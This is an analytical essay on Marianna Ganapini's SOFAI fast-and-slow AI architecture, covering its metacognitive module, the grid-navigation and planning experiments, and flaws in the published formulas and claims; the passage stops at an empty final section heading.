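# Marianna Ganapini on metacognition as the governing component of fast-and-slow AI

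## 2021: the first design and the ideas behind it

Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini is a philosopher of mind and artificial intelligence. Since 2021 she has worked with computer scientists at IBM Research and several universities on SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), a design for programs that combine two kinds of solver. Fast solvers answer from past experience or training data, while slow solvers reason or search through the problem and run only when called. A separate metacognitive module either accepts each fast answer or calls a slow solver. Psychologists use "metacognition" to mean monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, and the module is an attempt to give a machine a simple version of this ability.

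Ganapini received her doctorate from Johns Hopkins University in 2017 and is now an associate professor of philosophy and data science at UNC Charlotte, according to her university profile, *Marianna B. Ganapini*. She was at Union College when *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) described the first version of the module. Seven of her nine co-authors had already published a proposal for fast-and-slow AI without her, and the new paper turned to the role of metacognition in it.

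### Fast and slow thinking in people

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman divided human thinking into System 1 and System 2 in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is quick, intuitive and often unconscious. It relies on rules of thumb, seldom comes with an explanation and makes mistakes, but it fills the gaps in what people know well enough for everyday life. System 2 takes over when a problem is too hard for System 1. It needs full attention and works by explicit reasoning, as in a long calculation.

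Practice can move some skills, though not complex arithmetic, from System 2 to System 1. As System 2 works on a kind of problem, it builds up experience that System 1 can later use with little effort. Ganapini and her co-authors give the example of reading in one's native language. The Stroop task shows how complete the move can be. *The expected value of control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013) uses this classic experiment to explain automatic thinking. People see a colour word, such as GREEN, in ink of another colour and have to name the ink colour. They find this harder than when the word and ink match, because they cannot help reading the word. If the task is to read the word, the ink colour gives them no trouble.

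None of this settles when System 2 starts work. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), two psychologists of reasoning, call this a crucial issue for dual-process theory, the family of theories that includes Kahneman's. They cite Thompson's 2009 argument that it is "essentially a metacognitive question". On her account, a fast process produces an answer and a feeling of how right it is, and a weak feeling makes slow thinking more likely. SOFAI copies this arrangement fairly closely. Its fast solver produces an answer and a confidence value, which rates how likely the answer is to be good.

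### Monitoring and control

Ganapini and her co-authors first define metacognition broadly, as any cognitive process that is about some other cognitive process, a definition they take from a 2011 book by the computer scientists Michael Cox and Anita Raja. They then narrow it to the processes and mechanisms that could let a computer system "both monitor and control its own cognitive activities", and credit this narrower definition to the psychologists John Flavell and Thomas Nelson.

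Flavell and Nelson defined metacognition somewhat differently. In her encyclopedia article *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025), the French philosopher Joëlle Proust traces their definitions to two conflicting hypotheses. Flavell, who coined the term, meant knowledge about thinking, and he and Henry Wellman treated it as a branch of social cognition. On that view, children cannot be metacognitive until they can attribute mental states to themselves, at around five. Nelson, with Louis Narens, described a feedback loop between an object level, which does the thinking, and a meta level, which keeps a running model of it. The meta level receives reports from the object level and sends commands back.

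The 2021 wording matches Nelson's in substance, since a system can monitor and control its own processes without any concept of a mind. Computer scientists already had the same loop in their theory. In their 2008 manifesto, *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja joined the monitoring of reasoning to its control and left room for "models of self". SOFAI has such a model, and its metacognitive module uses it for most of its more careful work.

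### The 2021 design, step by step

A fast solver takes every new problem first. The authors assume that it works in constant time, so a bigger problem does not take it longer. Once it returns an answer and a confidence level, the metacognitive module starts.

The module first checks quickly whether enough time and memory remain to finish its own deliberations. If not, it accepts the fast answer. Otherwise it compares the confidence with the expected reward, the average score that the system predicts for the task. If the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake, the module also accepts the fast answer. The authors expected this to happen often, but in 2021 they did not give a formula for "high enough".

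If the module does not accept the fast solver's proposed action after the quick check, it runs a careful check. It looks up a slow solver's past rewards on this task and the expected cost of running it. It also looks up the expected reward of the proposed action and multiplies that by the fast solver's confidence. The module calls the slow solver only if the expected gain in reward is greater than the expected cost.

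As an invented example, suppose the proposed action has an expected reward of 10 points and the fast solver's confidence is 0.6, so the fast answer counts for 6. If the slow solver has averaged 9 on the same problem, the gain from using it is 3 points. The module calls the slow solver if the computing time it needs is valued at 2 points, but not if it is valued at 4. The 2021 paper gives no rule for converting computing time into points, so somebody has to choose one. The paper describes the multiplication as a risk-averse choice. That makes sense if the stored reward is already an average over good and bad outcomes, because multiplying by the confidence then discounts the fast answer a second time and makes the module more likely to call the slow solver.

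The lookups go to the model of self, which stores:

- the solvers' past decisions on specific tasks
- the time and memory that each solver used
- the rewards that those decisions earned
- the time and memory available now
- the expected reward for solving a task
- the resources that the module itself has used in the past

The last entry is there because deciding whether to think harder also takes work. A module that weighed every case at length could waste the time the fast solver had saved, so the authors use two checks and put the quicker one first. Two further stores, a model of the world and a model of others, hold knowledge about the tasks, the environment and any other agents in it. An updater keeps all three current in the background, so the system's record grows as it works. Problems that once needed a slow solver can later go to a fast one, which is SOFAI's counterpart to learning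 to read.

The design allows for tasks that fast solvers handle better than slow ones, especially once experience has built up. People, for example, are good at perception, which System 1 handles.

The quick check uses the fast solver's reported confidence without adjusting it, so a solver that is confidently wrong will pass. The record of its past failures might have revealed the problem, but only the later, careful check uses that record. The design therefore depends a good deal on whether the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.8 turn out to be good about 80% of the time.

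For the reasoning behind the careful check, the authors point to neuroscience. Shenhav and colleagues had proposed that a region near the front of the brain, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, works out whether mental effort is worth making. They call the quantity it estimates the expected value of control:

$$EVC(signal, state) = \sum_i \Pr(outcome_i \mid signal, state)\cdot Value(outcome_i) - Cost(signal)$$

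The "signal" is a way the brain could exert control, such as concentrating on the ink and ignoring the word, at a given intensity. The "state" is the current situation, including the task's difficulty and the person's motivation. For each signal, the brain adds up the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and subtracts a penalty for the effort. It then picks the signal with the highest total.

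Later experiments have given the theory some support. In the studies reported in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, people performed best when they expected both a higher reward and a better chance that effort would earn it. SOFAI's careful check makes a much simpler comparison of the same kind. On this theory, the brain chooses what to control and how hard, along a continuous scale, whereas the module makes a single yes-or-no choice. People also find effort unpleasant in itself and will give up some reward to avoid it, while the drawback of a slow solver is that it uses time and memory.

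The 2021 design also makes a large simplification, which the authors openly acknowledge. They assume that the system has enough past experience with "exactly the same problem" to estimate the rewards. A system with that much experience of a problem hardly needs to deliberate about it. In Kahneman's account, new and difficult problems go to System 2, so the assumption leaves out the case in which the choice between fast and slow matters most. The authors were already working on a version for planning problems that would judge how similar a new problem is to old ones.

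### Proust, Carruthers and the two checks

Ganapini and her co-authors compare the quick check to the rapid, unconscious assessments that people make of their own thinking, citing a 2013 book by Proust and a review article by Ackerman and Thompson (2017). They compare the careful check to conscious introspection, citing the philosopher Peter Carruthers.

In a blog post, *How does metacognition work*, Proust explains her view with the case of someone who feels that she knows a name but cannot recall it. The search for the name is brain activity with features of its own, such as how soon it starts and how coherent it is, and the brain has learned which features tend to come before success. It uses them to predict the outcome without consulting the content of the thought, and the person experiences the prediction as a feeling of knowing. Proust rejects the ideas that the woman looks inward and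 sees the name in her memory, or that she infers from beliefs about herself that she knows it. Such feelings are usually reliable because the brain keeps recalibrating them against results, but they can mislead, since people get a strong feeling of knowing from wrong fragments as well as right ones.

Much of her evidence comes from creatures that cannot describe their own minds. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, discusses rats that had to judge which of two smells was stronger in a mixture, then either wait several seconds for a reward or give up and start again. Their willingness to wait differed between right and wrong choices about the same mixture, so the smell and its usual reward could not explain their behaviour. Infants of 12 and 18 months also searched longer for a hidden toy when they had pointed to the correct box. In a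 closer parallel to SOFAI's quick check, people at the same level of uncertainty answer or decline a memory question depending on the payoff, so they too weigh confidence against what is at stake.

The fit is still imperfect in one respect, because for Proust only the cues are unconscious. The feelings they produce are conscious, and she thinks they have to be to guide decisions flexibly.

Carruthers starts with a different problem, how people know what they themselves believe and want. He argues that they interpret themselves much as they interpret others. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (Carruthers 2011) summarises the theory, in which people use a single "mindreading" faculty to interpret both themselves and others, and it works only from sensory evidence. When people interpret themselves, that evidence includes inner speech and mental images, which nobody else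 can observe, but they still have to interpret it and can get it wrong.

Carruthers relies heavily on experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion, such as one supporting higher tuition fees when they oppose them. Those who believe they freely chose to write it later report less opposition to higher fees. Those who believe they had little choice do not, although their essays are typically no better or worse. Carruthers thinks the free choosers feel bad about writing the essay and pick the questionnaire answer that makes it look less bad. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would know they were lying, which ought to make them feel worse.

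Proust's and Carruthers's accounts conflict as theories of the human mind. When a reader of Proust's blog post suggested that her view was close to Carruthers's, she replied that the two seemed "strongly incompatible" to her. Her main reason was that monkeys and rodents can predict whether they are right without reading their own minds. Carruthers and Williams (2019) keep the traditional meaning of metacognition, which requires a process to represent another process in some way, not merely control it. A quick check that represents nothing about the thinking it regulates would not be metacognition in that sense. "Introspection" is also an odd word for Carruthers's view, since he denies that people have any privileged inner view of their judgements and decisions.

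So the 2021 paper's pairing works only as a loose comparison, taking speed from Proust and deliberateness from Carruthers. Either of two existing theories would have covered both checks consistently. Proust herself recognises two levels of metacognition, one based on feelings and one based on beliefs about one's abilities, and the second can revise what the first decided. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, likewise separate a System 1 form of metacognition from a System 2 form.

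Carruthers's view does fit the careful check, though the paper doesn't mention this. The module learns about its solvers from a log of what they did, what resources they used and how it turned out, and an outside observer could keep the same log. The module therefore gains self-knowledge in the way people learn about others, which is roughly how Carruthers thinks all self-knowledge works.

### Is this ordinary algorithm selection?

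Computer scientists have long used algorithm selection, also called portfolio selection, in which a program examines a problem and predicts which of several algorithms will do best on it. SOFAI's metacognitive module chooses between a fast solver and a slow one, so a sceptic could say that it is algorithm selection on a small scale, described in psychological terms.

Ganapini and her co-authors deny this in one sentence, writing that their arbitration differs because of the character of the two kinds of solver and the way the module controls them. The first half of that reason is weak as it stands, because a portfolio can hold algorithms of any character, and calling one fast and another slow does not change what the selector does. The design itself supports a better argument. A standard selector chooses among fixed algorithms, but here the fast solver draws on a record that grows as the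 system works, so one member of the portfolio keeps changing.

The second half is easier to defend. A typical selector chooses a solver from features of the problem before any solver has run, whereas SOFAI's module decides after the fast solver has answered, using the answer and the solver's confidence as evidence. SATzilla, a well-known selector for logic problems, also briefly runs a few solvers before choosing. But a solver for such problems either finds a solution or doesn't, while SOFAI has to judge an answer that may be wrong.

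The 2021 design looks like a special case of algorithm selection in which one solver always runs first and a rule decides whether using another is worth the extra resources. It still counts as metacognition in Cox and Raja's sense, which is broad enough to cover ordinary selectors as well. It would be more useful to know whether the design works better than a plain selector given the same solvers, but the 2021 paper reports no experiments.

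### Are there two systems, and does a machine have them?

Other critics dispute the psychology. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that dividing thinking into two types is a mistake, because the features that are supposed to occur together (speed, lack of awareness, lack of intention, lack of control) often don't. Skilled typing, for example, is fast and hard to describe, yet people do it on purpose. Even supporters of the theory have moved away from Kahneman's labels. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* notes that Keith Stanovich and others now prefer to speak of Type 1 and Type 2 processing, because "systems" is misleading.

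Ganapini has since conceded part of this in a paper on another subject. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI now filters information before either human system processes it. Citing Melnikoff and Bargh, the paper accepts that the two-system picture is "reductionist", but adds that it is widely used because it has proved "highly operationalizable", meaning easy to turn into something one can build or measure. This is a weak defence of the psychology, since a picture can be useful and popular but still false. However, SOFAI does not need all of the psychology to be right. Its careful check compares gains with costs, which would work just as well with five solvers as with two. SOFAI's designers left out the case of several solvers for simplicity.

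In *Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2020), Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan wrote that machines do not think fast and slow in the sense that humans do, although the analogy can still inspire the people who build them. They found that engineers use it loosely. Most engineers agree that machine learning stands for fast thinking, but they often fail to separate training a model, which may be very slow, from applying it. There is no agreement on what should stand for slow thinking. The analogy can also mislead users, who may trust a machine because they imagine human thought behind its pauses. The abstract of *Thinking Fast And Slow In Human-Centered AI* contains a similar complaint, that many AI methods make only a token reference to Kahneman and treat "fast" as another word for "neural network".

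Some of this doesn't apply to SOFAI, where a fast solver is defined by what it relies on and how its running time behaves, and need not be a neural network. The likeness to human thinking does fail elsewhere. In the Stroop task, people have to work to suppress a fast response that interferes with the slow one, whereas SOFAI's metacognitive module can discard a fast answer without effort.

In their 2025 papers, Ganapini and her co-authors replied to this kind of criticism by saying that they imitate the interaction of the two modes, not the brain. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens their 2021 argument that studying how people acquire abilities such as common sense and adaptability could help to build them into machines. If the machinery is different, evidence from humans can suggest a design but cannot show that it will work. That leaves the more modest hope in the 2021 paper, that a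 system with both kinds of solver and a module to choose between them would be faster, more flexible and better at making decisions than a system with only one.

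## 2022 to 2025: the grid navigation experiments

The first experiments came a year after the design. In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) had SOFAI cross a 9×9 grid 1,000 times. After about 450 trips, its fast solver was making most of the moves. The team later revised the metacognitive module and published new results in two 2025 papers. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*, gives the fullest account. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025), in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, covers the same grid work and adds some settings that the journal paper omits.

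### The task and the solvers

SOFAI starts in one cell of a grid and has to reach a goal cell whose location it doesn't know. It can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, but each move has a 10% chance of taking it to a different cell from the one it chose. It loses 4 points for each move and gains 10 for reaching the goal. It also loses 50 points each time it violates a hidden constraint. Some constraints apply to cells and others to directions of movement, so moving right, for example, might be penalised anywhere on the grid. The main results come from 10 random grids, each with 18 penalised cells and 4 penalised directions. SOFAI made 500 trips on each grid, choosing between its solvers at every move.

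The fast solver looks up what happened after earlier moves from the same cell and picks the move with the highest expected reward. If it has no record of the cell, it picks at random. The solver has five versions, which ignore the record and move at random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time.

The slow solver uses multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model of how people choose between options that are good in different ways. The 2022 paper illustrates it with a student choosing lunch. For taste, she rates a salad 1, a burrito 5 and a vegetable pasta 2. While she thinks about taste, each dish gains or loses according to how far its rating is from the average of the other two, so the burrito gains 3.5 while the salad loses 2.5 and the pasta 1. Her attention then shifts at random between taste and health, and the gains and losses add up until one dish reaches a threshold.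 In symbols, the preferences $P$ change at each step by

$$P(t+1) = S\,P(t) + C\,M\,W(t+1)$$

where $M$ holds the ratings, $W$ picks out the quality she is thinking about, $C$ makes the comparison with the other dishes, and $S$ carries over earlier preferences and makes similar dishes compete more strongly.

On the grid, the options are the available moves. Each has two ratings, one for how good it is under the constraints and one for how good it would be without them. The authors first produce these ratings with Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. The slow solver therefore starts with knowledge of the grid that the fast solver has to gain trip by trip.

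### How the module chooses

In the 2021 design, a wrong move could pass the quick check if the fast solver had high confidence in it. The new module guards against this by setting its trust in the fast solver to either the solver's confidence in the move or the share of its past moves that violated no constraint, whichever is lower.

The safeguard matters because confidence can be a poor guide to quality. In the 2022 paper, confidence depends on how often the system has made a move in a given cell and how much the resulting rewards varied. A move that the system usually makes there gets a confidence close to 1 even if the result is equally bad every time. The record is also limited, because it is a single figure for the whole grid and cannot separate the cells where the fast solver does well from those where it fails.

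This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the rest of the rule. The fast solver proposes moving right with 0.9 confidence, but only 70% of its past moves avoided a violation. Risk aversion, a setting from 0 to 1 for how serious mistakes are, is 0.8.

1. The module takes the lower of 0.9 and 0.7, so its trust is 0.7.
2. It would accept the move immediately if the trip were going about as well as usual and trust were above the risk aversion. The trip is going well, but 0.7 is below 0.8, so the module continues. On confidence alone, the move would have passed.
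3. It divides the time that the slow solver is likely to need, 20 milliseconds, by the time left, 100 milliseconds. The cost is 0.2. If it were above 1, the slow solver could not finish in time and the module would accept the fast move.
4. Very occasionally, the module skips the remaining comparison and chooses between the solvers at random, so that it keeps learning about both. This becomes rarer as risk aversion rises and stops altogether at 1. Here it doesn't happen.
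5. The module expects a reward of −60 if it calls the slow solver and −90 if it accepts the proposed move, a gain of 30 points. The magazine article explains that the module rescales the gain to make it comparable with the cost. If 30 points become 0.3, the gain exceeds the cost and the module calls the slow solver. With a cost of 0.4, it would have kept the fast move.

The final comparison also includes a correction from reflection, described below:

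$$\text{expected gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{slow solver's expected time}}{\text{time left}} - \text{reflection}$$

Risk aversion also affects this comparison, because a higher setting makes the penalties count for more in the expected rewards.

Step 2 has a sign error as printed. The module is meant to tolerate trips that are only slightly worse than average, so a trip fails the printed test if its reward is below 0.95 times the average. That would work for positive rewards, but rewards before the goal are always negative. If the average is −100, the threshold is −95, and a trip at −97 fails even though it is better than average.

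The 2022 version divided the trip's reward by the average and checked for a low ratio. Both numbers are negative, so a low ratio means the trip is going well, and that test was also the wrong way round. Later results in the journal paper fit the older test better. Lowering the factor from 0.95 to 0.5 made SOFAI use the slow solver less, but under the printed test SOFAI should have considered it more often. The code may therefore differ from the printed rule, so it is unclear which trips got the extra scrutiny.

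### Reflection

Fabiano and colleagues report that after every 25 trips, the module checks whether it should have used the slow solver more. It goes back over the last 20% of the trips in its record, keeps each one up to the first move made by the fast solver, and has the slow solver redo the rest. If the new versions are better, the module becomes more likely to call the slow solver in future.

The journal paper scores each trip by multiplying its reward by its length, so a score closer to zero is better. It then computes

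$$reflection = \frac{\sum_i \big(score(old_i) - score(new_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big|score(old_i) - score(new_i)\big|}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. According to the text, it is positive when the slow solver did better, but the printed formula gives the opposite sign. For example, an old trip that earned −120 in 12 moves scores −1,440, and a slow solver's version that earned −60 in 10 moves scores −600. The old score minus the new one is −840, so reflection is −1 and the module becomes less likely to call the solver that did better. Swapping the two scores would fix this. The code probably has them in the right order, because turning reflection on increased the use of the slow solver in 29 of the 30 comparisons that the paper reports and left it unchanged in the other.

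### The main results

SOFAI did best with the fast solver that moves at random 25% of the time. It averaged 69.55 milliseconds a trip and a reward of −121.50. The slow solver alone averaged 235.84 milliseconds and −208.07, while the fast solver alone took 1.32 milliseconds but scored −452.64. The other versions of the fast solver gave these averages:

| Random moves by the fast solver | Reward, fast solver alone | Reward, SOFAI | Time, SOFAI (ms) | Moves per trip, SOFAI |
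|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3,244.77 | −213.22 | 206.91 | 12.10 |
| 75% | −1,280.35 | −179.07 | 147.82 | 10.90 |
| 50% | −721.18 | −146.21 | 110.34 | 10.12 |
| 25% | −452.64 | −121.50 | 69.55 | 9.44 |
| 0% | −621.68 | −156.37 | 99.61 | 16.31 |

SOFAI was faster than the slow solver in all five cases and earned a better reward in four. It probably beat the slow solver, the better of its two parts, because the slow solver never learns from its trips, while the fast solver inside SOFAI can reuse the best moves either solver has made. According to the 2022 paper, a fast solver working alone has no access to the slow solver's experience. A fast solver that never moves at random can get stuck in loops, so it does worse than one that moves at random 25% of the time.

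The authors overstate these results a little. They write that SOFAI beats the slow solver "on all counts", but the slow solver averaged 11.47 moves per trip, fewer than SOFAI took with the 100% and 0% versions. The magazine article makes a similar claim beside a table for the 0% version, which shows that SOFAI's trips were clearly longer.

The results also vary widely from trip to trip. The standard deviation of the reward is 191 for SOFAI's best version and 437 for the slow solver, each larger than the corresponding average. Averages over 5,000 trips vary much less than single trips, but those trips come from only 10 grids, and the paper doesn't report results for each grid or a significance test.

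The 2025 papers also leave out a useful comparison with reinforcement learning alone. The slow solver's ratings come from Q-learning, and a program could simply make the highest-rated move, without deliberation or a metacognitive module. The 2022 paper included two reinforcement learning programs as baselines, one trained to avoid the penalties and one to ignore them, and described their results as comparable to SOFAI's.

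In a separate test with the 25% fast solver, the authors raised SOFAI's risk aversion from 0, the lowest setting, to 1, the highest. The average number of violations fell from 1.75 to 0.94, the reward improved from −201.44 to −121.50, and the slow solver's share of the moves rose from 22% to 34%. The violation counts do not quite match the rewards, since 9.44 moves and 0.94 violations should give a reward of about −85 before any bonus for reaching the goal, not −121.50. The authors may have counted the moves that broke a constraint rather than the constraints broken, and a single move can break more than one.

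The reward and its standard deviation at a risk aversion of 1 are the same as in the main results, so the main results with this fast solver evidently used that setting. Trust can never be higher than 1, so at that setting no move passes the quick test, and every move for which there is time goes to the full comparison. At a setting of 0, almost any level of trust is enough to pass. The trust rule, the module's most interesting safeguard, therefore makes almost no difference at either of the two settings the authors compare.

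### The ablation tables

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues ran an ablation study, which changes or removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. They varied the tolerance in the quick test (0.5, 0.95 or 1), turned reflection on or off, and ran all five fast solvers on grids with three or four penalised directions, which made 60 versions of SOFAI. The slow solver alone had a better average reward than 59 of them.

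SOFAI was still faster in 56 of the 60. Its best result came on grids with three penalised directions and the fast solver that never moves at random, where it earned a reward of −38.42 in 11.97 milliseconds. The slow solver alone earned −40.26 in 63.03 milliseconds, so SOFAI reached about the same quality in a fifth of the time, which would be a good result for a design meant to save effort. With four penalised directions and the same fast solver, SOFAI violated far fewer constraints than the slow solver but took more than 40 moves a trip, and its reward fell to around −210, compared with −157.71 for the slow solver.

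The authors do not explain why these tables disagree with the main results. They used a newer computer, which explains the shorter times but not the change in the slow solver's reward. The reward went from −208.07 to −157.71 with the same number of penalised directions, probably because the grids were different.

Risk aversion was probably different too, although the paper does not give its value for the ablation runs. Under the printed rule, the tolerance would have no effect at a risk aversion of 1, yet it had a large effect in these runs. With the 25% fast solver, four penalised directions, a tolerance of 0.95 and no reflection, SOFAI averaged 1.72 violations and used the slow solver for 21% of moves, close to the earlier figures at a risk aversion of 0. If the ablation runs did use a low setting, SOFAI's clear advantage in reward may depend on high risk aversion, and the authors have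 shown that advantage on only one set of grids.

The text also claims that reflection improves every measure at every tolerance. In the tables, reflection improved the reward in 23 of 30 comparisons but made SOFAI slower in all 30. Five of the seven cases where the reward got worse involve the fast solver that never moves at random, even though the authors say reflection helps to correct that solver's loops.

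### Skill learning, adaptability and cognitive control

The authors describe three patterns in the results in human terms and call them emergent. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) offers a sensible standard for such terms. Under that standard, an algorithm gains no extra scientific validity from psychology by having System 1 and System 2 characteristics, and the distinction is only as useful as the advantages it brings.

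"Skill learning" refers to the shift from slow to fast solving. When the fast solver never moved at random, SOFAI switched to relying mainly on it after about 150 trips. When the fast solver moved at random 25% of the time, the switch was almost immediate, so the best-performing version of SOFAI hardly went through a slow phase. When the fast solver was completely random, SOFAI kept relying mainly on the slow one, as it should.

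The shift saves time, but each grid has one start and one goal, so SOFAI is learning a route that it travels 500 times. Someone who has learned to read can read a new page, but the authors did not test whether SOFAI's experience on one grid helps on another. The metacognitive module itself learns little beyond the averages in its record and the reflection value. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a dissertation on how people acquire metacognitive abilities, argues that a system should be able to learn metacognitive control itself and turn it into routine.

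The authors define "adaptability" as recognising one's own abilities and limits and making the best use of them. The main results are good evidence that SOFAI does this. With a completely random fast solver, it came within about 5 points of the slow solver's reward, although the fast solver alone scored −3,244.77. The ablation tables are much less favourable. With the same fast solver, four penalised directions, a tolerance of 0.95 and reflection on, SOFAI scored −1,051.17 and called the slow solver for only 25% of its moves, compared with 28% when it used the far better 25% version of the fast solver. In those runs, the metacognitive module largely failed to detect that the fast solver was choosing moves at random.

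"Cognitive control" is the ability to recognise a high-risk situation and act more carefully. SOFAI acts more carefully when its risk aversion is set higher, as designed, but it does not recognise the risk itself, because a person chooses that setting. The authors' example is someone who slows down over a simple sum because it is part of an exam, and who knows without being told that exams matter.

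The 2022 paper's claim that SOFAI moves in a "human-like" way is weaker than any of these. The authors compared SOFAI's trips with trips generated by MDFT, not with those of people. MDFT has reproduced some patterns in human choices, but it is also SOFAI's slow solver. Some resemblance was guaranteed because SOFAI used MDFT to make many of its moves.

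## 2023 to 2025: planning and language models with checkable answers

On the grid, SOFAI could judge a move only by the penalties that followed it. Plans are easier to judge because a program can simulate a plan and count the goals it reaches. A planning problem has a starting situation, a list of possible actions and a set of goals, and the solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goals. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a mechanical arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time.

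Ganapini co-wrote two papers that apply SOFAI to planning. In the first, a 2023 preprint, the metacognitive module still relied partly on the fast solver's confidence. In the second, the 2025 magazine article that also covers the grid work, the module relied on the simulation instead.

### The 2023 preprint

Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Slow Planning*, used a language model called Plansformer as their main fast solver. Team members had built it by fine-tuning CodeT5, a model for computer code, on planning problems and their solutions. It writes a whole plan at once, and its confidence is the average probability it gave to the pieces of text in the plan. The slow solver was Fast Downward, a conventional planner that searches through sequences of actions.

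The module multiplies Plansformer's confidence by its track record, the average share of goals that its past plans met. If the result is at least 0.6, a validator simulates the plan, and the module accepts the plan if it meets at least half of its goals. If the result is below 0.6, the module usually compares the resources Fast Downward would likely need with the quality of the plan it already has, much as in the 2021 design.

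Under this rule, if confidence and track record are both 0.9, the module accepts a plan that misses half its goals, even if Fast Downward has plenty of time to find a complete one. The validator has already detected the missing goals, but the high confidence outweighs them.

The team tested the system on 700 Blocksworld problems with a limit of 60 seconds each, and counted a problem as solved if the plan met at least half of its goals. Fast Downward alone solved 586, and SOFAI with Plansformer solved 671, which is 14.5% more, although the paper reports 19%. The plans that counted as solutions met about 93% of their goals on average. The average time rose from 12.3 to 18.7 seconds with Plansformer.

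SOFAI did save time on a harder kind of planning, in which the goals include what other agents know. For instance, one agent may have to learn which way up a coin is lying while another stays ignorant. Plansformer could not handle such long problem descriptions, so the fast solver reused the stored plan from the most similar past problem. SOFAI solved 222 of 240 problems in an average of 14.5 seconds, while the slow planner alone solved 149 in 42.7 seconds. But a version that picked a stored plan at random solved 181, so some of the gain came from accepting half-complete plans rather than from recognising similar problems.

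### The 2025 planning version

In the 2025 article, Fabiano and colleagues simplified the module. The validator calculates the share of goals that Plansformer's plan meets, and the module accepts the plan only if it meets all of them. Otherwise, the module estimates the problem's difficulty from features such as the number of actions and goals, and looks up how long the slow planner took on similar problems. It calls the slow planner if there is enough time.

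This version never compares expected rewards and does not use reflection. Plansformer's confidence doesn't matter either, since an incomplete plan fails whatever the solver's confidence. This removes the 2021 design's dependence on well-calibrated confidence, but it also makes the module less metacognitive, because the validator scores the plan the same way regardless of which solver produced it. Only the time estimate uses information about the system's own solvers.

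The main test covered six standard kinds of planning problem, with 100 problems of each kind and a limit of 60 seconds. The team paired Plansformer with Fast Downward and, separately, with LPG, a planner that finds plans quickly but often makes them longer than necessary. These are the averages:

| Planner | Time (seconds) | Problems solved | Shortest possible plan found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 2.21 | 70.83% | 68.00% |
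| Fast Downward alone | 17.07 | 76.17% | 76.17% |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 8.72 | 84.33% | 81.00% |
| LPG alone | 0.66 | 100% | 45.50% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.44 | 100% | 76.17% |

With Fast Downward, all of the gain in problems solved came from two kinds of problem. In Blocksworld, Plansformer solved 68% and Fast Downward 51%, but together they solved 83%, because each could solve problems that the other could not. In Briefcaseworld, the combination solved 23%, the same as Plansformer alone. The time check seems to have helped there, because Fast Downward nearly always ran out of time. Calling it after every failed plan would have pushed the average time above 46 seconds. The actual average was 27.7 seconds, which suggests that the module skipped many calls that would probably have failed.

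On the other four kinds, Fast Downward alone solved everything in about a tenth of a second, while SOFAI took about two seconds because it always runs Plansformer first. A simple selector that sent those four kinds straight to Fast Downward would have solved as many problems overall and cut SOFAI's average time from 8.7 to 7.4 seconds. SOFAI's records would have supported such a rule, but the design gives the module no way to skip the fast solver.

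LPG already solved every problem, so SOFAI could improve on it only by finding shorter plans. It did so because Plansformer's valid plans were nearly always the shortest possible, and the metacognitive module used them whenever it could. But the validator checks only whether a plan works, so the module would have accepted long plans too. LPG is also more than three times as fast as Plansformer, the "fast" solver. Running both programs on every problem and keeping the shorter valid plan would have taken about 2.87 seconds, not much more than SOFAI's 2.44, and should have found at least as many shortest plans.

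The article calls the LPG pairing the best on average for finding shortest plans, although its table puts the Fast Downward pairing ahead, 81% to 76.17%. It also says SOFAI goes beyond the usual method, in which a language model proposes a plan and a program validates it, and lists abilities such as breaking problems into parts. The planning tests did not use that ability. The tests show that a validator and a second planner make a language model's plans far more reliable, with some further benefit from the time check.

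### When the slow solver is worth avoiding

Fabiano later helped apply the same arrangement to robot movement, without Ganapini. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) tests it on 3,000 problems in which simulated robots must find their way around obstacles. A neural network proposes a path, and the module accepts it only if it reaches the goal without a collision. Otherwise the module calls one of two slow solvers. One repeatedly optimises the next stretch of the path, while the other makes small corrections at each step to avoid obstacles.

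With the optimising solver, the combination cut the average time from 5.71 to 4.98 seconds and solved slightly more problems, 85.1% instead of 84.8%. In open spaces with a few large obstacles, it cut the time from 3.44 to 1.47 seconds. The step-by-step solver took 0.66 seconds alone. Adding the neural network raised that to 0.98 seconds but increased the success rate from 82.0% to 84.1%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends mainly on how much slower the slow solver is than the fast one, which also explains the mixed planning results.

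The check again did not assess quality, and this time the average quality score fell, from 0.844 to 0.780. The accepted paths were often longer or closer to obstacles than those of the optimising solver.

This work also gives better evidence of skill learning than the grid experiments, in which SOFAI travelled the same route 500 times. The researchers retrained the neural network on the slow solver's successes and tested it on unseen obstacle layouts. Training on the step-by-step solver's successes raised the network's success rate from 36.3% to 49.5%. With the optimising solver, the rate rose only from 25.8% to 30.3%, probably because that solver's long routes are hard to copy for a network whose input covers only its immediate surroundings.

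### Giving a language model another try

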